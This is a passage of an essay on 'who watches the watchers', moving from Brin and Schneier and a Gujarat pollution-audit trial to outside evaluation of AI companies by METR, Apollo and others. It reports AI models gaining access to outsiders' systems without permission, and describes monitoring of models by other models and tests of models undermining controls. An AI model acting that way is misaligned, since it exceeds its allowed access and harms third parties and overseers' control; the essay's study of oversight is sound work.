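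David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, has made the broadest case for publicity. In *The Transparent Society* (1997), he argues that surveillance will spread regardless of the law, and that citizens should insist on being able to watch the powerful in return. In *On Surveillance and Privacy* (2010), he calls for this using the phrase "watch the watchers". He has challenged privacy advocates to name one period when laws kept an elite from watching others for long, and says no one has given him a major example.

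Schneier's *Privacy and Power* (2008), which *Wired* published as *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replies that equal disclosure does not help people with unequal power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases, open a record or add the driver to a watch list, but the driver can do nothing comparable with the officer's name. Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines the value of new information to them. Doubling the information doubles its value at an exponent of one and multiplies it by eight at an exponent of three. He has no measurements to support this, so it only illustrates how the same exchange can widen a gap in power.

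Schneier wants governments to be open and ordinary people to have privacy. His example is Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interview on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury.

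Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008) points out that Crespo's recording is just what Brin recommends. He asks who would decide which people are powerful enough to be watched, and expects the powerful to write the definition and exploit its exceptions. To counter unequal power, he would set elites against one another, as regulators and companies or unions and managers already are, and let citizens pool their strength in campaign groups. He admits that elites "keep rediscovering tricks of secret collusion."

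Brin (2015), in *What elites DO to us is more important than what they know*, adds that citizens need to see only enough to deter officials from harming them, even if the state sees more. He cites a woman in Philadelphia who searched local businesses for security footage after police beat her boyfriend. The footage she found cleared him of assault and led to charges against two officers. In the discussion below the post, he says that protecting whistle-blowers would leave every NSA employee unsure whether a colleague might talk. This directly counters collusion, because a conspiracy becomes riskier with each member who could profit by exposing it.

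Brin has the stronger argument about equality, since Crespo's recording worked even though he had far less power than the detective. But both cases depended on prosecutors and courts that were willing to act, and Brin accepts that watching back can work only "in a society that is already largely free." He and Schneier agree about cameras pointed at the police but disagree about whether laws can also stop the police from watching everyone else. Street videos do little to settle that disagreement, because they can show a beating but not a search of a secret database.

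### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Much of this debate rests on anecdotes, but economists have tested oversight of overseers in a randomized trial. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, which they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor more work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

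The trial covered 473 factories, about half of which stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

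Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of factories above the legal limit for soot and other fine particles. In the repeat readings, 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

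Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, and some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new one. Better auditors therefore cannot explain the result, but the same firms had different incentives to tell the truth under each system. Schneier's remark that outside auditors do not care what they find does not hold for the old system, where their findings could affect whether they were hired again the next year.

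The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from rechecking, because the same factories received all the changes together. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Auditors would still want to please the factories that hire them if rechecks were the only change, and they could still take bribes if they were paid more but not rechecked. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize when it began.

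The researchers avoided an endless chain of inspectors by treating the colleges' readings as the truth. This was reasonable because the colleges were not allowed to audit these factories and so had no business with them to lose. A factory could still have tried to bribe a college, but only during an unannounced visit and after paying off an auditor it had not chosen.

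## The rule applied to AI companies, auditors and regulators

The law required factories in Gujarat to have an audit. AI companies still mostly decide for themselves whether outsiders may inspect them. Schneier has argued that it is government's job to make such companies trustworthy.

### What Schneier has written about AI

In his talk *AI and Trust* (2023), Schneier distinguishes trusting a friend, whose character people know, from trusting an Uber driver, a stranger who works under rules. He expects people to treat a conversational AI as a friend, although it is a service run by a company with its own interests. He doesn't think the market will make these companies trustworthy, so he wants laws that make them disclose how they train and use AI, along with safety rules, ways to detect violations and penalties large enough to deter them. He also criticizes lawmakers for trying to regulate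 AI systems instead of the people who build and control them.

Schneier gave the talk nearly three years before outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, so it doesn't discuss how to organize such work. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders treat AI as a technology that increases the power of whoever uses it. Schneier favours public AI in both the talk and the book, meaning models that governments, universities or nonprofits build and the public can hold to account. People who distrust a company's model would then have an alternative, though somebody would have to oversee the public model too.

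Most of the people designing oversight of AI companies reason similarly, but their arguments don't depend on Schneier or Juvenal. They take their models from banking, accounting, aviation and nuclear power, so applying Schneier's rule and vocabulary to their work is an interpretation.

### Companies that write their own safety rules

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone to build a biological weapon. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. A policy that did not mention a practice scored 0% on it, and one that met the highest standard scored 100%. Anthropic came first overall with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.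 The median was 18%.

Many of the policies lacked the people and bodies that might resist a reckless decision:

| Safeguard in the policy | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%, the other eight 0% |
| Risk committee on the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the other nine 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, the other nine 10% or less |
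| Promise not to interfere with outside findings | None | All twelve 0% |

A risk officer or board committee is useful because it separates the people who judge a danger from those under pressure to release a product. High scores do not guarantee that separation. Anthropic's officer approves decisions to train and release models, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job is to make those decisions or to challenge them. OpenAI's leaders can decide without its safety advisory group, though a board committee can reverse their decisions.

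The scores measure what companies promise, and what they do may be better or worse. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its policy had promised. The scoring also required judgment, and the scorers disclose a conflict of interest. They worked at SaferAI, a research group that had helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its policy, and G42 came third.

Schneier distinguished between tactical and strategic oversight of the National Security Agency, and the distinction also applies to AI companies. In its policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," which is only tactical oversight.

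The companies keep the strategic decisions because they can rewrite their own policies. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. It published long explanations, which let outsiders judge the new policy but gave them no say in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended removing the promise as necessary for flexibility.

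California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish these policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. But the law could also encourage companies to make few or vague promises, which are harder to violate.

Companies also have to protect themselves against their own staff, and access logs are not enough. The logs would not show, for example, that an engineer had hidden a recording device in an executive conference room.

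### Proposals for auditing, and for auditing the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify the safety and security claims of the companies with the most advanced AI. The auditors would see confidential material and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At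 the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so every audit possible today depends partly on the company's honesty.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose financial ties and would standardize their contracts, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between the industry and auditing would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The Gujarat trial supports the concern about shopping around, but it also changed who paid the auditors. Brundage and colleagues only urge people to explore alternative ways of paying auditors.

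They do apply the rule to auditors. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. They also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Before the board existed, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another. The board inspects and disciplines firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its rules, and the commission answers to Congress and the courts.

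In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the commission $50 million, partly because it had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The people who supplied the lists included former board employees whom KPMG had hired. A cooling-off period before such hires might have helped, but one of the people involved still worked at the board.

Some likely auditors helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess AI companies from the inside. These contributors know the work, but they also stand to gain if demand for audits grows. Not every listed author endorses every claim in the paper.

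### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In September 2026 Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but it cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

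METR's best-known criticism of Anthropic came five days later, but under older and stricter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication, but did neither. After hearing from the company, they made minor changes and kept their conclusions.

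Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. If so, the reassurance weakens as the models improve. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that an outsider with only the published report could not have reached.

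Redaction mattered much more in November. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included some fifteen staff interviews. METR's staff estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

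Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

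METR still disagreed with Anthropic after getting the new access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but they thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. This was tactical oversight of a rule that Anthropic had set itself and remained free to change.

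Preparing records for METR also exposed a gap in Anthropic's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and disclosed three incidents in which the models gained access to outsiders' systems without permission. The search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff, rather than METR, found these transcripts in August, when the company looked again because it had to hand over its records.

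Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. It found no further incidents as serious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Only a machine can read that many transcripts, but using a model to check the records of related models resembles Hurwicz's circle of guards. The check works only if the reviewing model is honest and does not miss the same problems they do.

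### Who checks METR

A month before Anthropic announced the access, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR had disclosed that some employees have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

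METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which removed the most obvious incentive to be lenient. It did use free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of a model, and it lists both tokens and access among the things AI companies have given it. Access may matter more than money, because an evaluator can do little without it. The fear of losing access could put pressure on METR, much as the hope of being hired again did on the Gujarat auditors. The critical reviews are evidence that METR has resisted this pressure so far, but they can't show what it might have written if its access had been guaranteed.

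No equivalent of the accounting board inspects METR. Critics can read its reports, and Anthropic can correct its mistakes, but Anthropic is also the subject of those reports. An outsider would need the evidence that Anthropic removed to repeat the November analysis.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organization works on agreed topics and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement also includes dispute procedures, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

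The access appears much narrower than the "employee level" Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he thinks the company has not kept Altman's pledge.

The details support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people, working under "scoped rules of access", examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Less than two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*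 (2026) had argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because the worst dangers may arise inside a company long before it has a finished model to test.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI's use of four assessors also helps, since one may notice what another misses, but they study different questions and so may seldom check the same work. METR now assesses both companies and can compare them, but any mistake in its methods could affect both assessments.

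### Regulators as overseers

A company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily, while a regulator can have the legal power to demand it. But the rule also applies to regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, a result now called *regulatory capture*. This can happen without bribes, because a regulator may depend on an industry for information or employ people who hope to work there later.

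The case of Carmen Segarra makes Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors less reassuring. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed her inside Goldman Sachs as an examiner and dismissed her in 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica reported in 2014 that the recordings showed her colleagues reluctant to confront the bank. The Fed rejected her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Even so, the recordings suggest that placing overseers inside a company does not ensure they will be willing to challenge it.

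AI companies also help write the laws that will govern them. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz thought parts of it were stronger than a rival bill, but he doubted it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. That would also have removed state regulators who might catch what a federal one missed. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous system. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended the company's wider record, citing its support for SB-53. He also called harsh criticism of companies like his a healthy feature of a free society.

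Lawmakers need technical help, and AI companies employ many of the people who can give it. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments should not have to supply all the expertise and speed themselves. Under their proposal, private auditors would do the inspections, using standards that government approves. This spreads the work, but the danger of capture remains because the auditors may come from the same industry.

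A demanding legal test makes it harder for a government to stop a dangerous model, as Calvin objects, but it also makes it harder for the government to punish a company that has displeased it. Schneier's essays on surveillance suggest dividing the power among institutions. A legislature would write the standards in public, and a court would review the regulator's orders. In an emergency, the regulator could act first and justify itself to the court soon afterwards, as the FBI already can. Schneier has not worked this out for AI, and the arrangement would still be open to Wittes's warning that judges who handle many such cases might grow close to the agency they are checking.

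Publication and whistle-blowing can expose a regulator as well as a company. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for protecting staff who speak up, and Microsoft and xAI 75%. Most of the other companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic's policy lets employees report violations anonymously to its risk officer, and sends complaints about that officer to the board. It also rules out contracts that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. SB-53 adds legal protection in California for employees whose job is to assess the gravest risks. It doesn't cover many others who might notice a problem, such as engineers on other teams.

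### Cost, secrecy and security

Close inspection requires people who understand advanced AI, and few people do. Brundage and colleagues admit that the supply of auditors has to grow fast without a fall in quality. They propose an accreditation programme for auditors and legal protection for good-faith auditing. For now, they recommend the deeper, second-level audits only for the leading developers, which fits Schneier's condition that checking is worthwhile where one failure could do great damage. METR's November assessment took about half a year of one person's working time in total, a tiny amount for a company of Anthropic's size. Gyges would reply that such a small effort shows how limited the oversight is.

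Companies also object that publishing the evidence would help competitors and criminals. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and would let auditors publish a summary while giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator with the full version of METR's assessment could judge whether Anthropic had removed only what would help its rivals, a judgment Anthropic now makes itself.

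Security is the hardest of these problems, because every evaluator is another insider. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to its account for using public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

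METR also limits what its own staff know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the damage one disloyal employee could do, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake in the evaluation.
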